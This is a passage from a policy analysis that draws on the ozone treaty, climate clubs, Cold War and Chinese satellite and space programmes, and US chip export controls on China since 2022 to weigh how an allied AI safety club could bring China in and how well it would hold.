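Suppose a country would have to spend $100 million to replace its CFCs and would get $20 million of benefit from its own cuts, so that complying would cost it a net $80 million. Its foreign trade in CFCs and products containing them is worth $150 million. It would lose the part of that trade it does with members if it stayed out, and the part it does with non-members if it joined.

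If the members' share of this trade is *p*, joining saves the country 150*p* and costs it 150(1 − *p*) in trade. It should therefore join if the difference is more than 80, which requires *p* to be above 77 per cent. In general, with a compliance cost of *C*, trade worth *T* and a payment of *S* from the other members, the country joins when *p* is greater than ½ + (*C* − *S*)/2*T*.

| Value of the country's trade (*T*) | Payment for joining (*S*) | Members' share of that trade needed before it joins |
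|---|---|---|
| $150 million | none | 77% |
| $150 million | $50 million | 60% |
| $60 million | none | it never joins |
| $60 million | $50 million | 75% |

The country with only $60 million of trade at stake might be a large one that makes CFCs for its own people, as China and India did. Even after everyone else has joined, the ban alone cannot bring it in. Adding a payment of just over $20 million is then enough, whereas without the ban the country would want more than $80 million. The ban and the payment therefore work best together, because the threat of the ban reduces the payment needed.

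### How much a penalty can buy

Nordhaus proposed a similar club for the climate. Its members would keep their domestic carbon prices above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions, with carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

No country joined without a tariff. At the two lower carbon prices, most or all countries joined even at low tariffs. At a carbon price of $50, the club came close to its target with a 5 per cent tariff, but at $100 some countries stayed out even at 10 per cent. In one example, the carbon price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined. The United States is then $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside if the tariff is 4 per cent.

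At mid-level tariffs, a target carbon price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price than a target of $50. Most countries preferred facing the tariff to making such expensive cuts, and the tariff did little harm because so few members were charging it. China joined in 63 per cent of the cases with a tariff, and India in 53 per cent.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is hard to believe of China. Barrett and Dannenberg show that retaliation raises the tipping point to more than half of the other countries, and can remove it. They tested the theory on students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. In one version, the gains from trade were small and a single player could impose the link between trade and the public good on everyone. All 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. When the link needed four votes and bound those who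 had voted for it, three quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. A club that expects retaliation should therefore sign up enough members before its penalties begin.

### What brought China and India in

In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the compliance costs of developing ones. At a meeting a year later, China announced that it would join, and the members raised the interim fund to $200 million (Hansard, 1991). India joined in 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 17 new members in the year after London.

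The money was probably decisive for China and India, which had known about the trade ban since 1987 and still held out for financial and technical help. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules for transferring replacement technology. However, the import ban had been in force for only six months when the London meeting agreed to pay, so the dates alone don't show how much the ban and the money each contributed.

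The evidence that the threat worked is better across all countries together. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg report Wagner's finding that, because of the trade restriction, early members caused others to join. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, also found that countries that liberalised trade tended to ratify the treaty's later amendments faster. Both findings probably apply more to small trading countries than to China, which had a huge domestic market.

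The rich countries were slow to pay. At the fourth meeting, a speaker complained that a "great many countries" had not paid their contributions, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. India had hoped for $2 billion but received little more than $10 million by 1995, according to Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995). India stayed in the treaty anyway. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund.

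Neither the threat nor the fund explains why the richest countries acted. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion, and that making the same cuts alone would bring it almost $1.4 trillion in benefits. Most of the benefit would come from preventing skin cancer deaths. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts of the late 1980s were what we would expect if each country had pursued only its own interest.

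The industry was also unusually easy to win over. DuPont, the largest American maker of CFCs, no longer earned much money from them because the patents had expired, and it was developing replacements (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). A worldwide ban on CFCs would create a market for the replacements. Imperial Chemical Industries, which had encouraged the British government to resist controls, later saw the same opportunity.

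Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, offers a partial test of the trade ban, because Article 4 of the ozone treaty restricts trade in it too. Gareau (2010) contrasts its delayed phase-out with the successful one for CFCs. So a trade ban can keep countries in a treaty without making them agree to give up a product they still want. The treaty's founders could replace most of the ozone-destroying products they wanted, and this was probably as important to its success as the penalty for staying out.

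### Catching a member that breaks the rules

China had been a member for more than 20 years when its factories caused the best-known breach of the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2013, although the treaty had banned its production worldwide.

A year later, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from two downwind stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and a computer model of how winds carry the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The gas came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, and probably from unreported new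 production (Nature Asia).

The measurements could not identify the industry responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that an environmental group and the *New York Times* had separately reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used the same two stations and found that by 2019 emissions from eastern China had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes a year, no higher than before 2013.

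China's membership had not prevented the cheating, but other countries could detect it without China's permission. It took them about five years to notice and another year to find the region responsible. The two stations happened to be in the right place, and The Conversation (2019) reports that the study also revealed gaps in the monitoring network elsewhere.

An AI regime would have no equivalent of those stations, because a secret training run releases nothing that a neighbouring country can sample from the air. Satellites may show a large data centre under construction, but the regime would still need inspections or reliable informants inside China much more than the ozone treaty did. A five-year delay in detection would also be far too long if the members' lead is less than a year.

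### What an AI club could withhold

In the joining formula, an AI club has leverage over China if *T*, the value of what China would lose by staying out, is large compared with *C*, the cost of obeying. Under the ozone treaty, the loss from staying out grew over time, because every country that joined was one fewer customer for an outsider's CFCs. But if an AI club's main threat is to withhold advanced chips, *T* shrinks as Chinese firms improve their own, and the club loses leverage.

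How much China would give up by complying depends on what the regime requires. Testing models for a few agreed dangers and reporting serious incidents would be a small sacrifice, and a reliable supply of chips might well persuade China to do both. Slowing frontier development would be a much greater sacrifice, similar to Nordhaus's $100 carbon price. A government that thinks AI will decide its economic and military future would probably accept almost any trade penalty rather than agree to fall behind.

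The penalty would also cost members more than the ozone treaty's ban did. Nordhaus says a successful club must be able to exclude outsiders at little cost to its members, and the tariffs in his model benefit the countries that charge them. DuPont could expect to gain from the end of CFCs, whereas Nvidia and ASML lose sales whenever their governments bar them from selling to China. Banning imports of Chinese AI services would cost the members' technology companies less, but China could still sell to every country outside the club and might retaliate by withholding minerals.

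Cash is unlikely to persuade China today, so the equivalent of the Multilateral Fund would have to be chips, perhaps in data centres that inspectors could visit. Members would also have to deliver them promptly, since China has less reason to tolerate delays than India had in 1995. The ozone treaty exempted non-members from the trade ban if they complied with its controls. A similar exemption would let China buy chips if it supplied data and passed a review, without joining an American-led coalition.

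The members can also offer to limit their own AI development, which China cannot obtain by building better factories. Iverson (2024) modelled a climate club in which a second tier of countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. First-tier countries then have a reason to raise their own prices, because the second tier has to follow. In the model, the club achieves about a third of the ideal cut in emissions. An AI club could ask China to slow down in proportion to its members' own slowdown. If Chinese officials fear an American superintelligence as much as Americans fear a Chinese one, a slowdown by the members that China could verify might be worth more to them than the chips.

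## Space programmes: when exclusion was followed by rival systems

China eventually joined the ozone treaty, but in space it has built its own systems. Its BeiDou satellites do the same job as America's GPS and Europe's Galileo. It was never admitted to the International Space Station, and it runs its own station, Tiangong. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, seven years after the United States and its allies founded Intelsat. Critics of an allied AI club can cite all three as evidence that a capable country will build what others refuse to share. This is a good argument against a club only if exclusion caused the rival systems and those systems harmed the club's members.

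### Intelsat and Intersputnik

In 1961 President Kennedy proposed a worldwide system of communications satellites to the United Nations. Congress created a private company, Comsat, to help set it up, and American officials at first thought Comsat might make a separate deal with each country. Pelton, who worked for Comsat in the 1960s, writes in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025) that European governments negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) records that 15 countries signed the interim agreement on 20 August 1964.

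The United States deliberately kept the founding group small. According to Forethought, within a month of the law that created Comsat, the United States decided not to negotiate through the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to want one vote each. Intelsat weighted votes by each country's expected use of the satellites. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes and could not fall below 50.5 per cent, close to the share MacAskill proposes for it in an AGI project. In return it promised to renegotiate, and the final agreement, in force from 1973, capped its share at 40 per cent.

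The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) notes that the Soviet Union was invited to join Intelsat in 1964, but would have had 0.5 per cent of the votes against 61 per cent for the United States. Soviet officials also disliked Intelsat's aim of running a single global system. They complained that members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and said the rule was meant to exclude East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China.

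In 1967 the Soviet Union proposed Intersputnik to its allies. Together they presented the plan to the United Nations in August 1968, offering every country an equal vote. Almost immediately, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Nine communist countries signed the final agreement in November 1971, but their equal votes meant little because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. Six months after the signing, Intersputnik was still testing its first satellite, while Intelsat had seven in operation and more than 50 ground stations.

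The gap was still wide in the mid-1980s. The table's figures come from the CIA's 1972 memorandum, Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*, and Pelton's *INTELSAT*, which he wrote while working for that organisation.

| | Intelsat | Intersputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Members in 1972 | 83 | 9 |
| Members in the mid-1980s | 110 | 14 |
| Traffic in the mid-1980s | about two thirds of all transoceanic telecommunications | four to eight hours of television a day, plus an unknown volume of other traffic |
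| Price of an hour of television in 1981 | 6,400 gold francs | 2,400 gold francs |

The gold franc was a unit of account for international telephone charges. The prices follow from Downing's tariffs for the first ten minutes and each minute after that.

Intersputnik was much cheaper but still attracted few customers. The Soviet Union paid for the satellites and gave India free use of one for nearly a year after an American-built satellite failed. In 1982, according to the CIA (1983), the Soviet Union offered Grenada a loan at 3 per cent for a ground station. Most of the new users were friendly governments, such as those of Angola, Libya and Nicaragua. Intersputnik's director general, Vadim Belov, told Saunders (2016), in *45-years of record achievements*, that its founders had meant it as a counterweight to Intelsat and that this task "was not accomplished".

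When the communist bloc broke up, Intersputnik's founders joined Intelsat, except for East Germany, which had ceased to exist. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* lists Romania as joining in 1990, the Soviet Union in 1991 and the other founders over the following decade, ending with Cuba in 2000. Intersputnik survives as a business that leases satellite capacity.

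China's case is more relevant to an AI club because Intelsat excluded Beijing. The government in Taiwan held China's place until it withdrew in December 1976, the date given in the United Nations Treaty Series. Beijing joined on 16 August 1977 and declared Taiwan's earlier signatures illegal. Until then, it had neither joined Intersputnik nor founded its own organisation. This doesn't prove that exclusion is harmless, because China was on bad terms with Moscow and could not yet build comparable satellites. But the Soviet Union built a rival even though it had been invited to join Intelsat, so technical ability and the terms of membership explain the two countries' choices better than exclusion does.

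### Cooperation between the two systems

The superpowers could use each other's satellites without belonging to the same organisation. In 1971 they agreed to route their hot line, the emergency link between Washington and Moscow, through two parallel sets of circuits, one on Intelsat and one on the Soviet Union's Molniya satellites. Each country would build a ground station that worked with the other's system. They drafted the agreement so that the Soviet Union would not have to deal formally with Intelsat. An AI incident hotline between the United States and China could avoid questions of membership in the same way.

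They also shared organisations with narrower purposes. Downing reports that the Soviet Union held 14 per cent of Inmarsat, which provided satellite links to ships, the largest share after the American 23 per cent. Soviet, American, Canadian and French agencies ran a satellite rescue system, COSPAS-SARSAT, that had saved 200 lives by the end of July 1984.

Commercial links followed slowly. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, a reprint from a 1989 US Senate document, reports that the Soviet communications ministry signed a memorandum with Intelsat in 1985 on using its network as a customer without owning a share in it. In December 1989 the US telephone company AT&T asked to send calls to the Soviet Union through Intersputnik because demand far exceeded the existing lines (Los Angeles Times, *AT&T Wants to Use Soviet Satellite*, 1989).

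Soviet engineers even adopted some of Intelsat's technical choices. The first Molniya satellites used frequencies of 0.8 to 1 gigahertz, but Molniya-2, launched in November 1971, used the same band as Intelsat, 4 to 6 gigahertz. The CIA thought the Soviets probably wanted room for more channels and users. A good AI test might similarly spread to China because Chinese developers found it useful.

### Galileo and BeiDou

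A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. Whoever runs the satellites can encrypt the most useful signals or deny them to an enemy. The American armed forces run GPS, so depending on it is risky for a rival's armed forces.

China was reminded of this in 1993, when American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying materials for chemical weapons to Iran. The United States got ports in the Middle East to refuse the ship, which spent 24 days in the Indian Ocean. Chinese accounts say that the Americans also jammed its GPS. Inspectors found no such materials on board. China began work on BeiDou in 1994 and launched the first satellite on 31 October 2000.

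China already had a navigation programme, BeiDou, when it agreed to join Galileo in 2003. It planned to contribute a little over €200 million, or about 2 per cent of the €10 billion that Galileo's initial constellation eventually cost. But the Europeans excluded China from the encrypted service they were designing for governments and from other sensitive parts of the project. By 2006 China was dissatisfied with its role. That November it announced that BeiDou would offer an open civilian service, and in April 2007 it launched the first satellite of a larger second generation. BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and the whole world from July 2020. The press has estimated its cost at around $10 billion.

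China's disappointment over Galileo probably affected BeiDou's timing and civilian ambitions. In 2003 many observers had expected China to keep BeiDou for its armed forces and use Galileo for most other purposes. It is harder to believe that full membership in Galileo would have stopped China from building a global system, because without one Chinese generals would still have depended on satellites that European governments could turn off in a war over Taiwan.

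Galileo is the best evidence that countries may build a rival system even when they have access to the existing one. European countries are American allies and could use the open GPS signal for free, but they built Galileo because they did not want to depend on a system under another country's military control. An AI club that offered China chips or access to models, but no say over when the supply might end, would leave China with the same motive.

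### The Wolf Amendment and Tiangong

In April 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from using government funds for bilateral work with the Chinese government, or with organisations tied to it, unless Congress and the FBI approve. Congress has renewed the rule, named after Representative Frank Wolf, in every annual budget since. Its supporters feared espionage. In 1999 a congressional committee had publicly accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs. The rule allows NASA to join multilateral projects that include China, but China has never been a partner in the International Space Station, which the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada run together.

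The dates make it very unlikely that the Wolf Amendment caused Tiangong. China approved its crewed space programme in September 1992, with a space station as the last of three stages, and put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. Its leaders approved construction of the station in September 2010, seven months before the amendment. China launched a small trial laboratory, Tiangong-1, in September 2011, and must have built most of it before Congress voted. It launched the core module of the present station in April 2021, and astronauts were living in the completed station by the end of 2022.

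Inviting China earlier might have made more difference. Russia had its own station, Mir, when the United States brought it into the international project in 1993, and it has not built another since Mir came down in 2001. But Russia was desperately short of money in the 1990s and welcomed a partner who would pay, whereas China could afford to go ahead alone by the time it was ready to build its station.

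The Wolf Amendment has not prevented all contact about safety. In 2021 NASA exchanged data with the Chinese space agency on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars, to avoid a collision. The two governments coordinated less well in Earth orbit. China complained to the United Nations that year that its space station had twice had to dodge satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX, and the United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of a collision. In both cases the governments needed only a channel that both of them used in time, and China did not have to share technology.

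### Did exclusion cause the rival systems?

In all three cases the outsider's own programme came before its break with the club.

| Rival system | Outsider's own programme | Break with the club | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersputnik | Soviet planners proposed relaying television from space in 1959 | the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat in 1964 | nine countries founded Intersputnik in 1971 |
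| BeiDou | China began work in 1994 | China became dissatisfied with Galileo by about 2006 | global service in 2020 |
| Tiangong | China approved crewed flight in 1992 and the station in 2010 | Congress passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011 | complete station in 2022 |

The Soviet Union launched its first Molniya communications satellite in April 1965, the same month as Intelsat's first satellite. Intelsat's voting rules can therefore help explain why the Soviet Union founded a separate international organisation to share its satellites, but not why it had them. The determination to compete did not make Soviet satellites advance quickly. The CIA's *Recent Trends in Soviet Satellite Communications* (1970) found that the system, then in its sixth year, still relied on essentially first-generation technology.

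Exclusion can still speed up a programme that already exists. An excluded country loses the club's help but has more reason to spend its own money. If the club would have done a share *h* of the work, and exclusion increases the country's own effort by a fraction *m*, the country will finish sooner as an outsider only if 1 + *m* is greater than 1/(1 − *h*). It has to increase its effort by more than about 11 per cent if the club would have done a tenth of the work, more than double it if the club would have done half, and increase it more than fivefold if the club would have done four fifths.

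Galileo offered China little of what it needed for a military navigation system, so a modest increase in Chinese spending would have made up for the loss. Chinese AI developers depend much more heavily on foreign chips. An embargo on them is therefore more likely to slow Chinese AI in the short run, though it also gives China a powerful reason to make its own. The formula also assumes that the outsider would build its own system either way. If the outsider would have been content to buy from the club, as China was with Intelsat, exclusion can create a new rival.

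### What a rival costs the original

Intersputnik did Intelsat almost no harm. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969 and, as Forethought notes, kept a near-monopoly of international communications satellites for more than a decade. The competition that eventually hurt it came mostly from its own members and from new technology. European, Arab and Indonesian satellite systems took regional business, and fibre-optic cables took telephone calls. In the 1980s the United States moved to license private competitors, and Pelton reports that more than 70 countries wrote to the American government with concerns. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An allied AI regime could be weakened in the same way if its leading member decided that the rules no longer suited its companies.

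In navigation, rival systems have helped each other's users. Most new phones combine signals from GPS, Galileo and BeiDou, and a phone that receives signals from more satellites can fix its position more accurately between tall buildings. The drawbacks have been military. The United States can no longer leave Chinese forces without navigation by denying them GPS, and China planned BeiDou signals that overlapped with Galileo's encrypted service, so that jamming one risked disrupting the other. In human spaceflight, Tiangong has done the International Space Station very little harm so far. Tiangong could matter more after the early 2030s, when NASA plans to bring the International Space Station down, if private American stations are not ready.

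A safety regime is more vulnerable to a rival than a satellite network is. Cuba's use of Intersputnik did not make telephone calls over Intelsat any worse, but a dangerous open-weight model released under another country's looser rules could harm people in member countries. Intelsat could keep its customers against a much cheaper rival because it sold a better service, but safety rules are mostly a burden on the companies that have to obey them. A rival regime with looser requirements, which China's new WAICO might conceivably offer, would therefore be attractive to governments. Members could offset this by giving chips or advanced models only to countries that followed their rules, provided the rival had nothing comparable to offer.

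A second centre would not necessarily be laxer. Chinese officials also fear losing control of AI, and two sets of tests might catch dangers that one would miss. Two centres could handle incident warnings through a reliable link, like the superpowers' hot line. Preventing misuse and slowing development are much harder to divide between two centres, because the laxer one can undo the stricter one's work.

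## Chip controls on China since 2022 and their effect

An allied AI club could build its embargo on existing controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan joined it in restricting chipmaking machines in 2023. These controls are better evidence than any Cold War case of how far an embargo can hold back Chinese developers. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because no government has made them depend on how those developers behave.

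### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rules. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The rules required companies to get a licence to sell China the best AI chips, which officials would normally refuse to grant.

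A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for processing power. Officials calculate this score by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

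Nvidia easily stayed under the second limit, on connection speed. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes the H800, a version of the powerful H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections. DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on connections, so that processing power alone could bring a chip under the rules. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 for processing power but had fast memory. This made it poor for training but good for running finished models, which depends more on memory.

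TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law covering only goods that leave America would have missed many of them. The bureau therefore used a foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign chip above the limits falls under American law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, so the rule also stops TSMC from making powerful chips for Chinese designers. The bureau applied a broader version to 28 Chinese organisations, including several supercomputing centres.

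The rules covered chipmaking too. A company needed a licence to send any American item, however ordinary, to a Chinese factory that it knew was making advanced chips. American citizens also needed a licence to help such a factory, even if they lived in China.

### Machines, memory and a global rule that lasted four months

The United States needed help from Japan and the Netherlands to control exports of chipmaking machines to China. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had withheld permission to send EUV machines to China since 2019, began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September 2023. Chinese factories bought heavily before the new rules took effect. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor that SMIC had made on DUV machines, which surprised many American officials.

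In December 2024 the United States banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had been buying from South Korea. The foreign direct product rule let Washington apply the ban to Samsung and SK Hynix, but Huawei had expected it and stockpiled the memory.

In January 2025, as its last step, the Biden administration issued a licensing rule for the whole world. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, while China stayed shut out. Most other countries faced a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s each over three years, although companies that met strict security standards could get more. No government has come closer to creating a chip club, but the standards aimed to prevent theft and resale, and members did not have to regulate the safety of their AI. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, arguing that it would burden American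 firms and insult friendly countries.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect this money as a tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

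The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the legal terms. Officials now review applications case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer, and it may ship China no more than half as many units of the product as it ships to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

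The table compares the main chips. The figures for the B300 and the Ascend 950DT are based on specifications published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

| Chip | Processing score | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | may be sold with a licence |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | Chinese-made |
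| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | may be sold with a licence |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | may be sold with a licence |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | barred |

China was slow to accept the offer. Within days of Trump's announcement, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China then began to license imports case by case and let the first chips through to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

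Sales did pick up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had been pressing staff to approve licences faster. But on 17 November, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumes no data-centre chip sales to China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

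Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed three days later that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, where it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of December 2026, American law allows sales of the H200 and weaker chips, but Nvidia is not planning any. Better chips, high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced machines remain off limits, and a November rule also restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

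A ceiling of this kind becomes stricter if nobody changes it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a fixed number of H200s would see its share of new computing power fall to 40 per cent of its initial level after one year and 16 per cent after two.

### China's share of the world's compute

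Researchers compare chips of different strengths by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak operations per second by those of an H100. The measure ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how many chips each designer had sold and then used company accounts and analysts' reports to divide them among buyers. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute had been shrinking, and at the end of 2025 they owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the five biggest American cloud companies. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

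Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mainly from customs records and Chinese production figures, that about 10 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. Smuggling may explain much of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. Google's five million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, so the total was roughly 20 million and Chinese companies' 5 per cent share was about one million. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is another 660,000, which would bring China to about 8 per cent.

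All of these numbers are uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their Chinese figures as minimums because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Individual sites are easier to check. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

### The chips China can make

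The supply of memory largely determines how many AI chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI therefore estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
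| Ascend 950DT | smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Huawei's total of 1.5 million chips is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s in computing power. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch's range. A third of Huawei's chips use foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year.

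Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in a single quarter made up only 2 per cent of its revenue. If the chips sell for about $30,000 each, China received about 80,000 of them, equal to about a tenth of Huawei's output for the whole year.

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's mainly because SMIC cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. A higher share of SMIC's dies probably also fail, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If a square centimetre of silicon has 0.2 fatal defects on average, about 26 per cent of dies the size of the Ascend 910C's will work, compared with 45 per cent of the 950's smaller dies. This is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller, even though doing so left it with less processing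 power than its predecessor.

The gap is likely to widen. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and expects the ratio to reach 17 by 2027. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply, and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 99 times as much computing as Huawei would have if it relied entirely on Chinese memory.

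Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's in running models than in training them. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers more than three times as much processing per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Huawei can also link 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72.

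Lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking equipment for China to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light, but the machine had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI also expects China's own advanced machines to arrive after 2030. Until then, SMIC will have to rely on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

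### How far behind Chinese models are

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Between 2023 and the start of 2026, Chinese models lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, on an Epoch AI scale that combines many tests of ability. The website *US vs China* quotes a Stanford report that puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percentage points in 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. That comparison probably exaggerates how much China has caught up, because scores bunch together as tests become too easy.

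A rough calculation shows how a large gap in compute can translate into a small gap in time. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows 2.5 times a year, as chip sales have, and better methods make each operation three times as useful every year. The leaders' effective compute then grows 7.5 times a year, so a developer with a tenth as much compute is only about 14 months behind. A developer seven months behind would have a little under a third as much.

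Chinese developers have probably done better than their compute alone would allow. They can read American research, distil American models and rent chips abroad, and they have become good at saving compute. Kyle Chan's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes how they favour designs that use only part of a model for each word, and how DeepSeek invented a way for a model to handle long texts with less compute.

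### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 its engineers wrote that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. It would be odd for a company to advertise a weakness it didn't have, although such complaints can excuse a weaker model and may attract subsidies.

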